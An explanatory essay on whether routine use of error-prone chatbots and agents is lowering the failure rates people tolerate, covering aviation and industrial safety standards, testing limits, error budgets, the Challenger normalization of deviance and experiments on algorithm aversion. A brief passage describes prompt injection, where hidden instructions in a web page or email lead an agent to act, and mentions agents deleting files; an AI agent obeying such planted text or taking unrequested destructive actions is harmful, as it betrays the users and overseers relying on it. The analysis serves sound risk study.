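# Whether everyday use of error-prone AI is lowering the reliability people expect

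## What failure rates software and safety standards allowed before chatbots

Chatbots and coding agents run on large language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and then generate an answer a fragment at a time. A chatbot may cite a court case that never existed. An agent, which uses tools to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, may delete a file it should have kept. Developers have made such errors rarer but haven't eliminated them, and people use the products on an enormous scale anyway. The worry is that daily contact with error-prone AI may be leading users, companies, courts and regulators to accept failure rates they would once have rejected, and that this habit may carry over to the safety limits for far more capable AI systems.

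Before chatbots, there were several reliability standards for software, and the failure rates they allowed differed by many orders of magnitude. Most software never had to meet the strict ones, so the worry that AI is lowering expectations can't rest on a single older, stricter standard.

### What a failure rate measures

A failure rate is how often a system fails to do what it should, measured per use or per hour of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) lists several measures that suit different kinds of system. For a system that constantly controls something dangerous, the natural measure is failures per hour. The emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor is idle most of the time, so engineers use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system does not work when needed. A telephone exchange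 or an airline booking system does more damage the longer it stays down, so a better measure is availability, the share of time in which it works. Each measure leaves something out. For example, two air traffic control systems can have the same total downtime in a year, but Littlewood and Strigini think a few long outages are probably less dangerous than many short ones.

"Acceptable failure rate" can refer to three different rates, each of which can change independently of the others. The expected failure rate is how often people think a system will fail. The tolerated failure rate is the highest at which they will keep using or buying it. The required failure rate is the highest that a contract, law or technical standard permits.

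Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) reviewed 774 AI applications and incidents for *AI Mismatches*, a study of why AI projects cause harm, and distinguished between expecting errors and tolerating them. They noticed that people who wear step counters expect miscounts and hardly mind them, whereas people who use AI to detect financial fraud also expect errors but need to catch and correct them. They plotted expected error frequency against tolerance for error on a three-by-three grid and marked the squares where harm is most likely. The grid is based on the researchers' reading of cases, with comments from outside experts, rather than on a survey of users. The distinction still holds, and it matters for interpreting almost any evidence on this subject, because a person who says "it makes mistakes" has reported an expectation without saying whether they tolerate those mistakes.

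Another grid in the same study compares the performance a developer can realistically expect with the minimum the task needs. A voicemail transcript can have several wrong words and still be useful, but a court transcript can't. The task determines this minimum, and the law or a contract may set a stricter or looser standard.

Someone who checks a chatbot's answers because they expect errors has correctly learned that chatbots make mistakes, but may not have lowered their standards. To show that standards are falling, one has to find a change in the tolerated or required failure rate.

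### The numbers in the strict standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software, such as shutting down a chemical plant when pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces two sets of ranges for the failure rates allowed at these levels, one for functions that act at most once a year and one for functions that run all the time.

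| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failure on demand | In frequent or constant use: one dangerous failure per |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

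SIL 1 allows a rarely needed safety function to fail almost one time in ten. Engineers accept this because the function only acts after something else has gone wrong, so an accident requires both failures.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on large aircraft, ties the permitted frequency of a failure to its severity. A minor failure, such as one that slightly raises the crew's workload, may occur about once in a thousand flight hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 hours for a major failure and about once in 10 million for a hazardous one, which might kill or badly injure a few people. A catastrophic failure, which causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, may occur no more than about once in a billion hours.

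The circular also explains where the one-in-a-billion figure came from. In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours. They guessed that a tenth of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a ceiling of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a collective ceiling was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred distinct ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, or one per billion hours.

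So the figure is a limit for a single failure condition, and the FAA says its numbers are not accident-rate goals. Meeting the limit is also not enough for approval. No single failure may bring down the aircraft, however low its calculated probability, and a manufacturer cannot rely on a calculation if experience shows that the failure can happen. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, at the permitted rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They thought this requirement was reasonable, given how many critical systems an aircraft has.

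Even the strictest required failure rate in common use grew out of an accident rate that people already tolerated. The Concorde regulators started from roughly that rate and worked backwards.

### Why software got a process instead of a number

A manufacturer with enough valves can measure how often they corrode, but software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software faults are design flaws, present from the start, and that in this sense a program is simply correct or incorrect. The standards followed the same logic. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sorts programs into levels by how much harm their failure could do. Daniels and Tudor quote its warning that developing software to one of these levels "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

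DO-178C requires rigour in the development work. The FAA calls the general approach development assurance, which means taking planned, systematic steps to gain adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a system's requirements, design and implementation. The steps are more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse. The FAA allows this approach because complex systems have too many internal states to test them all. For development errors, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, replaces the objective "extremely improbable" with a level of confidence in the development process, such as Level A.

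IEC 61508 works in much the same way. According to the software vendor itemis's glossary, the figures in the SIL table apply to random hardware failures, while process requirements for each level address faults in specifications and software. But IEC 61508 relies less exclusively on process than DO-178C. It recommends statistical testing of software, strongly at SIL 4, and an optional annex lists how many hours of failure-free operation would support each level for existing software.

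Specialists still disagree about whether software should have to meet a numerical failure rate. Daniels and Tudor think it should not, because the statistics assume the same chance of success on every run. They give the example of a program with a counter that overflows at 65,536, which would work 65,535 times and then fail with certainty. Another program, which mishandles 29 February, could run from March 2016 for 35,040 hours without a fault and fail the next day. Littlewood and Strigini argue that it is unreasonable to exempt software if every other part of a system has to meet a numerical target.

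Butler and Finelli seem to reconcile the two correctly. A program is right or wrong on each given input, but the inputs are unpredictable, so its failures look random from outside and can be described by a rate. Daniels and Tudor are left with a narrower but serious objection, that the rate holds only for one version of the software in one environment, and either can change without anyone realizing that the change matters.

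### How much testing a low failure rate takes

Testing runs into a hard limit here, and a few lines of algebra show where it is. Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now run n trials, see no failure, and ask how large p could be before such a clean run would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of less than 5%, the limit is where

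(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That means below 1% after 300 trials and below 0.1% after 3,000. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. The same reasoning works for hours of operation, and the annex to IEC 61508 uses it. Software at the top of SIL 4, in continuous use, needs 3 billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence.

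One unit would have to run for about 340,000 years to show a failure rate below one per billion hours. A thousand units running at once would still need more than three centuries. Daniels and Tudor add that the test must start over after any failure, and normally after any change to the software.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114,000 years with ten copies, about as many as they thought anyone could usually afford. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some period without failing should give even odds that it will last the same period again. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours of failure-free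 operation before giving even odds on another billion.

Fixing bugs during testing yields diminishing returns, because the common bugs show up first and the rare ones take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a military-style command and control system, each gain in reliability required proportionally more testing than the last. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

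Nobody has ever shown by testing beforehand that complex flight software fails less than once in a billion hours. The FAA defends its figures on the grounds that aircraft designed under them have been acceptably safe in service, which is a good argument, but one that can only be made after the aircraft have flown. Much higher failure rates are easier to detect by testing. If a system fails on one use in fifty, a few hundred trials are enough to find that out.

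### What ordinary software promised

Outside these industries, software came with almost no guarantees. The GNU General Public License of 1991, which covers a great deal of free software, supplies the program "as is", without warranty, and leaves the user with the entire risk of its quality and performance. Commercial licences used much the same language, and AI companies have kept it in their own terms. In the 1990s the consultants Edward Yourdon and James Bach argued for "good enough" software, on the grounds that past some point customers gain more from an earlier release or another feature than from another bug fix. Opponents considered this an excuse for shoddy work. Both sides accepted that commercial software shipped with known defects, but they disagreed about how many were acceptable.

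Large internet companies later defined "good enough" with numbers. Their usual measure is availability, which engineers count in nines. "Five nines", or 99.999%, allows 5.26 minutes of downtime a year according to Google's *Availability Table*, and three nines, or 99.9%, allows 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, consider 100% the wrong target for practically everything. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* mentions pacemakers and anti-lock brakes among the exceptions. In Google's *Embracing Risk*, the engineers say that a service should be "reliable enough, but no more reliable than it needs to be". Another nine can cost a hundred times as much as the last, and a person whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a service with 99.99% reliability from one with 99.999%.

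An error budget is the gap between a service's reliability target and 100% reliability. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template for a mobile game service, a 99.9% target gives a budget of 0.1%, so if a million requests come in over four weeks, a thousand may fail. While the service stays within budget, the team keeps releasing new features. If failures exceed the budget, the team halts every change except urgent fixes and security patches until the service meets its target again. Google regards a service that beats its target by a wide margin as wasteful.

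Google's list of considerations for choosing a reliability target starts with the level of service users will expect, and also includes what competitors provide. After buying YouTube in 2006, Google gave it a lower target than its business products because the site was growing fast and new features mattered more. Under this method, a company could lower its target if users came to expect less.

Some failures count differently against the error budget than others. Google contrasts a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Both could produce the same number of errors, but in the second case the engineers would consider taking the whole service down until they had fixed it.

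A chatbot that gave false answers to 2% of questions would fall far short of the standard for flight controls. Its error rate would also be 20 times what a 99.9% availability target allows, but that comparison is flawed because availability normally counts requests that a service failed to handle, and a chatbot that promptly returns a false answer has handled the request. The errors would not breach an "as is" software licence. People who say that AI has lowered the bar need to specify which standard they mean. The billion-hour figure for flight controls is usually the wrong choice because no one ever applied it to search engines or word processors.

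A fairer comparison is with the failure rate people accepted from whatever did the same job before. A database query returned the stored figure every time, so replacing it with a system that has a 2% error rate is a step down. In other cases, a person did the job. Littlewood and Strigini remarked in 1993 that human surgeons fail often enough for a moderately dependable surgical robot to reduce the risk to patients. This is an early example of the human comparator, the rule that an automated system is good enough if it fails no more often than people doing the same task.

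### How a language model's errors differ from a bug

A conventional bug is in a specific place in the code. Daniels and Tudor agree with the statisticians they criticise that if a program fails in certain circumstances, it will fail again whenever those circumstances repeat exactly. Once somebody fixes the code, that failure stops. Bugs also cluster: in one numerical library that Daniels and Tudor cite, about 80% of the components had no known defect, so an engineer who finds one fault has a good idea where to look for more.

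A language model usually generates its answer by random sampling. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software picks one according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next. Developers can turn the sampling off, which makes the output far more repeatable, but a small change in the question's wording may still turn a right answer into a wrong one. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes the errors as seemingly random, spread across topics instead of clustered around hard ones, and delivered with the same confidence as correct answers. The essay compares models with people, not with older software, and gives no figures for how evenly the errors of early 2025 were spread. But the lack of clustering distinguishes model errors from software bugs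 as sharply as it does from human mistakes.

A language model's errors can't be traced to a faulty line of code as an ordinary bug can, though both may look random from outside. Saxena and colleagues write of an irreducible degree of uncertainty in any AI inference. A useful name for the result is probabilistic failure, meaning that a system produces a wrong or harmful output some fraction of the time on the same kind of input, with no single fault to repair. Developers can reduce that fraction by retraining the model or adding a step that checks its answers, but they can't mark the problem as fixed the way a programmer closes a bug report. When a payroll program gets one payslip wrong, the sensible response is to find out why, whereas after one wrong chatbot answer it is to ask a few hundred similar questions and count the errors.

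## Why repeated errors might lower standards, and why they might not

Anyone who uses a chatbot every day unintentionally keeps a rough version of that count. Most answers turn out right, and the wrong ones usually do no serious harm. Theories from sociology, risk research and marketing make different predictions about how this experience affects the failure rate people will tolerate, including whether it rises or falls. The most pessimistic theory comes from a sociologist's study of a space shuttle accident.

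### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of its booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. According to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. A NASA engineer warned in 1977 that leaving the joint as it was would be "unacceptable". Inspectors first found erosion on a ring that had flown after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. NASA kept flying, and as more damaged rings came back, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA also waived its own requirements for the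 O-rings, which made it acceptable to fly with minor erosion.

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman's appendix to the commission's report, describes a "gradually decreasing strictness" in NASA's reviews. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when someone cut it to a depth of one full radius, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman thought this was nonsense, because the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, and any erosion meant that the engineers didn't understand the joint. Similarly, a new bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, even if the bridge doesn't collapse.

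He found the same drift in the rules for the main engines. NASA had originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run twice that long without failure. After some turbine blades cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, abandoning the factor of two. The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure, but some at NASA argued for counting only a blade that had broken completely. By that definition no engine had ever failed, which shows how an organization can reduce its failure rate to zero without repairing anything.

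The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and officials treated this record as evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights show only that the chance of disaster is probably below about 12% per flight. Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79% (0.99²⁴) if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. The record was therefore likely under either estimate and gave almost no help in deciding between them.

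The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls what happened the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a breach of its own safety rule as normal because no disaster has followed. She explains how sensible engineers could see the damage this way at the time. After a flight with damage, the next often came back with less or none, which suggested that they had fixed the problem. They didn't expect very unusual damage to happen again, and some damage became so common that they took it as the shuttle working as predicted. Each decision to fly also set a precedent for the next, and newcomers who objected learned that this was how things were done.

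Vaughan told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’* that the archives showed NASA consistently following its own decision-making procedure, though she had expected to find managers who knowingly risked lives. NASA grounded the shuttle for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but normalized ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to survive. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of treating foam loss from the fuel tank in much the same way.

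### Applying the idea to AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are prone to the same drift. It draws on four mechanisms from research on Challenger and other disasters.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. At NASA it eventually reversed the burden of proof, so that engineers had to show a launch was unsafe to stop it. Barkett and colleagues see a similar reversal in AI, driven by competition between companies and between the United States and China. False assurance from success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. An AI company does this when it releases a model that has passed its tests, sees no incident, and concludes both the model and the tests were sound.

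Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way an organization's layers and divisions hide the seriousness of a problem, even when nobody is concealing it. People throughout NASA knew about the O-rings, but senior officials depended on the project engineers' own assessment of the danger. In an AI company, safety researchers' concerns may likewise never reach the people who decide on a release, or may not influence them. The last mechanism, weakened oversight, is clearest in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work that the FAA nominally supervised. Similarly, AI developers mostly write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

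Barkett and colleagues admit they "cannot offer a smoking gun". They picked three famous disasters, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends badly. Companies that faced the same pressures without an accident aren't in the sample. The evidence from AI, such as resignations by safety researchers and revisions of company policies, would look much the same if the companies were learning from experience.

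The proposed test is to examine the timing and direction of those revisions. If developers are learning, changes should follow new safety information, whereas if they are normalizing deviance, changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and make the wording more permissive. The test is sensible, but its results would be hard to interpret because a rival's release also provides safety information. Developers can watch how the new model behaves in public and may honestly conclude that one of their own rules was too strict.

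The argument is also about companies, and only part of it applies to ordinary users. A person asking a chatbot for a recipe has no management layers and no captured regulator. Past success can still give them false assurance, and they may also face production pressure if they use the chatbot at work.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already applied Vaughan's idea to trust in model output. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the core of Rehberger's essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger objects that companies let agents take consequential actions based on output that nobody should trust, and then relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an agent that reads the text follows them. A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety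 here than it was for the shuttle, because an attacker can wait until an agent has access to something worth stealing, whereas an O-ring fails when the physical conditions are bad enough.

### Whether there was a rule to break

Normalization of deviance requires a rule that a group has set itself. NASA had one, since the design allowed for no erosion. Most consumer software had no such rule, and when companies released the first chatbots, there was no accepted limit on how often a program could be wrong when users could ask it anything. Some of what looks like people lowering their standards may therefore be people forming standards for the first time.

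Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that where no mature standard exists, industry practice becomes the baseline, and conduct that would otherwise have looked deviant becomes the standard. They consider this a reason for more alarm, and they may be right, because a bad first standard can do as much harm as a good one that has weakened. But setting a bad first standard is a different process from lowering an existing one, and it would leave different evidence. Investigators would not find waivers or overruled engineers, because there would have been no earlier standard to waive.

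Vaughan's theory fits better where people had a rule before AI arrived. Security engineers had long taught that a program must not act on untrusted input without checking it, so Rehberger describes a real breach of that rule. The theory also fits a software team that required a second programmer to review every change and now lets an agent's changes through unread.

People also observe different things in the two cases. O-ring erosion was a near miss, a sign of a much worse failure that hadn't happened yet. A wrong chatbot answer is the failure itself, so a user who notices that one answer in twenty is wrong has feedback that NASA never had, and could estimate the error rate fairly accurately. Rare, severe AI failures are more like the shuttle case. Someone who has let an agent work unsupervised 300 times without losing any data may feel that this is a lot of runs, but can conclude only that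 the chance of a loss is probably below 1% per run. That is not nearly enough assurance for a company's customer database.

### What people put up with in return for a benefit

Research on acceptable risk offers a more ordinary explanation, that people use flawed products because the benefits are worth the flaws. The engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), thought that society had reached acceptable balances between a technology's benefits and its harms by trial, error and later correction. He tried to estimate those balances from accident statistics. Otway and Cohen's *Revealed Preferences* (1975) quotes his best-known results, that people seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that the acceptable risk seemed to grow with roughly the third power of the benefit. By that formula, if a technology became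 twice as beneficial, people would accept about eight times the risk.

Otway and Cohen refitted Starr's data and got very different results. For voluntary activities, acceptable risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8, so doubling the benefit would multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5. For involuntary activities, excluding natural hazards, the exponent was about 6, which would multiply it by about 64, but that curve was fitted to three data points. They concluded that perceived benefits and costs are related, but probably not by a simple formula.

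If Starr was right in general, people tolerate a chatbot's errors because the chatbot is useful and they chose to use it. They would tolerate more errors as it becomes more useful, and fewer when an employer or a government office forces it on them. Repeated exposure to errors would make no difference on its own.

Starr's method assumes that people accept the risks they live with. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues checked this by asking members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from vaccination to nuclear power. They judged that the activity should be safer half of the time, and that its risk was acceptable only 40% of the time. So people were living with many technologies they considered too dangerous.

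Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans whom they recruited online in 2013. This time, participants called the risk acceptable in 66% of their judgments and said the activity should be safer in 26%. Fox-Glassman and Weber think it more likely that many of the activities had become less risky than that familiarity had lowered people's standards. They note that the US smoking rate had nearly halved. The two groups of participants also differed, and the first may have been unusually strict. Whether someone calls a risk acceptable depends on both their standard and how large they think the risk is, so a change in the answer can't show which of the two has changed. Surveys about AI have the same problem if the products change between one survey and the next.

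The link between perceived benefits and accepted risk is also uncertain. In 1978 people accepted somewhat higher risks from activities they considered more beneficial, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such relationship.

Their result for cars suggests that people can use something every day for decades without coming to think that it is safe enough. Participants who had first rated the risks wanted motor vehicles to be almost eight times safer, although few dangerous machines are more familiar to Americans. The figure is rough, since it comes from 33 people who also wanted skiing to be 12 times safer.

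### Forgetting what came before

Ecologists explain falling standards differently, through shifting baseline syndrome. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* defines it as a gradual decline in accepted norms and expectations for the state of nature. It can happen between generations, when younger people never saw what older people remember, or within one person's life, when their sense of change doesn't match the real change.

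At Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, 73% of the older beach fishers regarded one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare there, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. The difference between generations varies widely across studies. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* describes a study in Alaska where the share of people who thought their water supply was deteriorating was over 70% lower among younger generations than among older ones. It also lists studies that found almost no difference, and notes that faulty memories could bias the comparison.

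For AI, the parallel would be an accountant who starts work in 2026 and has only ever known software that sometimes invents figures. She wouldn't have lowered her standard, because she never had the old one. A survey could look for this by comparing newcomers with colleagues who did the same job before chatbots. The analogy with fish stocks is limited because they mostly declined, whereas AI products can improve. If they do, newcomers would start with a stricter baseline than people who used the early versions.

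Users might stop posting screenshots of absurd chatbot answers while minding the errors as much as ever. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change (2019)* describes a similar pattern in Twitter posts about the weather. As the same unusual temperatures recurred, people soon stopped remarking on them, but the temperatures still made them just as unhappy.

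### Disappointment, and the case for stricter standards

According to expectation-disconfirmation theory, which comes from marketing research and which Richard Oliver set out in an influential form in 1980, customers' satisfaction depends largely on the gap between what they expected and what they got. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, a user who expected 2% will be disappointed, while one who expected 10% will be pleased. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes could therefore raise satisfaction by lowering expectations, even if its answers stayed the same and the user still needed the same accuracy for their tax return.

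A company that sets its reliability target partly by what users expect, as Google does, might still relax the target when it sees satisfied customers. The product would then get worse even though no customer had decided to accept less.

The theory also helps explain why repeated errors might make people stricter. People who expect a machine to be almost perfect are more let down by its mistakes than by those of a human colleague, whom they expect to slip occasionally. Experiments have found that people sometimes abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less than a person does, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. This aversion should fade as people learn what to expect from AI if high expectations are the cause, but it should persist if people simply hold machines to a stricter standard.

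### Two illustrations with invented numbers

The numbers below don't come from any study. The first illustration shows what gradual adaptation would look like. Suppose a person's tolerated failure rate, T, moves a fifth of the way each month towards the failure rate they experience, F:

new T = T + (F − T)/5

A hypothetical user initially tolerates a 1% error rate but meets errors 10% of the time. Their tolerance rises to 2.8% after one month, 4.2% after two and 5.4% after three. If an update then cuts the error rate to 2%, their tolerance falls to 4.7%, 4.2% and 3.7% over the next three months. This kind of habituation reverses when products improve. In Vaughan's account, by contrast, each relaxed decision becomes a precedent that still applies after the equipment improves.

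F stands for the errors a person notices, so if they catch only half of them, their tolerance drifts towards 5% instead of 10%. In the model, a person who tolerates no more than 1% should stop using a product that fails 10% of the time, and without exposure they can't adapt. Adaptation therefore requires a reason to keep using the product, such as an employer who insists or the lack of an alternative. It should be strongest where people have the least choice, which is where Starr's account predicts the least tolerance.

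The second illustration is about checking. Suppose that it costs a user 10 to check an answer, in time or money, that checking catches every error, and that an error they miss costs 100. If the error rate is p, leaving an answer unchecked costs 100p on average, so checking is worthwhile when

100p > 10

The user should therefore check answers when the error rate, p, is above 10%. At an error rate of 20%, the average loss from an unchecked answer is 20, so the user should check. If the product improves and the error rate falls to 5%, the average loss is 5, so they should stop. Their standard hasn't changed, because they weighed the average loss against the effort of checking both times. But someone who saw them go from checking carefully to not checking at all might conclude that AI had made them careless.

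However, errors now get through in five of every hundred answers, up from none when the user checked everything. The user is still better off, because the average cost per answer has fallen from 10 to 5, but other people may be worse off. If each missed error also costs someone else 300, the total average cost of an unchecked answer is 20, and the user has stopped checking too soon from everyone else's point of view. The break-even error rate also falls as missed errors become more costly. If a missed error costs 10,000, checking is worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 0.1%.

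### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Most of these accounts can explain why people keep using a chatbot that makes mistakes. Their predictions differ more clearly when the error rate stays the same for a long time or when it falls.

| Account | If errors stay as common | If errors become rarer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalization of deviance | Groups waive or loosen rules they already had | The looser rules remain |
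| Gradual adaptation | Tolerance rises towards the experienced rate | Tolerance falls again |
| Benefit and choice | Tolerance changes only if the benefits or the freedom to refuse change | The same |
| Shifting baselines | Newcomers accept more errors than people who remember the older tools | Newcomers become stricter than early users |
| Expectation-disconfirmation | Disappointment fades, but people need the same accuracy for a given task | Satisfaction jumps, then fades as expectations catch up |
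| Cost of checking | People check as much as before | People check less |
| Harsher judgment of machines | People who see errors leave or demand more | People still demand more of a machine than of a person |

A single survey or month of usage data can't distinguish a lower standard from other reasons for accepting more errors. A researcher would need to offer people the same task twice, at different times, with the same stakes and a known error rate. If people accept a higher error rate the second time, and checking is no harder and the product no more useful, their standard has probably fallen. For a company, the researcher would also need a written rule from before it adopted the AI, the date the company relaxed that rule, and a record of what it had just learned or which competitor had just released a product.

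Another test is to compare compulsory with voluntary use. Suppose an employer requires half its staff to use an error-prone assistant and lets the rest choose. If the required users end up accepting more errors than the volunteers, that supports adaptation, and if they accept fewer, that supports Starr. The comparison would have to include volunteers who stopped using the assistant, because those who kept using it probably minded its errors least from the start.

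## Experiments on how people react to machine errors

In an experiment, researchers can decide at random who sees a machine make mistakes, so the results don't depend on who chose to keep using it. The findings seem to conflict. In some experiments, people judge machines more strictly than they judge other people, and stop using the machines after a few mistakes. In others, they copy wrong answers from an AI even when they could find the right ones with a click.

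### Watching an algorithm get things wrong

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the best-known evidence that people judge machine errors strictly. It reports five studies with 206 to 1,036 people each. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and used application data to predict how well real students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. One group watched the model make 15 predictions and learned after each how far off it was. Another got this feedback on their own predictions, a third got both kinds of feedback, and a control group got none. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

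In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, a forecasting model beat the human forecasters. But people who had watched the model work were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than they did. The researchers think people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Someone who accepted the same error rate from both would have rejected their own forecasts before the model's.

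In several of the six experiments in *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, whether they were judging a picture or forecasting which songs would be popular. According to Mimikama's *People's opinions are given less attention than machine advice*, people guessing someone's weight moved their estimates 45% of the way towards advice labelled as a computer's and 30% towards advice labelled as a person's. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Logg and colleagues also found that professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate.

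The two results are compatible because Logg and colleagues gave people advice without first showing them the algorithm's mistakes, while Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing its mistakes. In four of Dietvorst's five studies, the alternative to the model was also the participant's own judgment, and algorithm appreciation weakens when people choose between an algorithm and themselves. So people seem to start with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it sharply when they see errors.

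People can also become more forgiving if they have some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three later studies in which people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Chatbot users can nearly always rephrase a question or edit the answer, so they may put up with more errors than people who had to accept or reject a fixed model.

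### Naming an acceptable error rate

On the first day that a Copenhagen hospital used an AI program to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, the program got the first patient wrong, and the team was surprised by how sceptical this made them. At a morning meeting, they asked colleagues how often human readers, and then AI models, may make mistakes on this task (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*). The average answers from 44 radiologists, radiographers and office staff were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002), and the effect size was large by convention (r = 0.5).

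Those averages leave out a 45th person, who would have accepted errors from people in 30% of cases and from AI in 80%. Including that person narrows the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. Everyone answered the question about people first, which may have affected the result.

The staff would accept far fewer errors from AI than the program made. It had made errors in 13% of cases in an earlier validation study, and human readers had differed from experts in 10% to 14% of cases. The department still used the program to sort patients, though a specialist later read every X-ray.

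Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, put a similar question to a much larger sample. In 2025 they mailed questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the other adults replied. They knew of no earlier study that had asked nationally representative random samples for the minimum performance they would accept from medical AI. One scenario described a nurse who correctly refers 84 of every 100 patients whose chest pain is a real emergency. The physicians wanted an AI to catch 95, and the public wanted it to catch all 100. Both groups also wanted the AI to refer only 50 of every 100 patients who didn't need a referral, compared with the nurse's 66.

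When the public demands perfection, they may be expressing how terrible a missed heart attack would be, and might still use a system that falls short. The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* attributes the difference between the groups to how they weigh missed cases against unnecessary investigations.

The Swedish survey is weaker evidence of a double standard than it looks, because it compares how many emergencies people would let an AI miss with how many a nurse actually misses, not with how many they would let a nurse miss. Someone appalled that 16 emergencies in 100 go undetected might want the nurse to detect 95 as well. Lenskjold and colleagues asked about both people and AI, so their 44 answers, though from one hospital, are more informative on this point.

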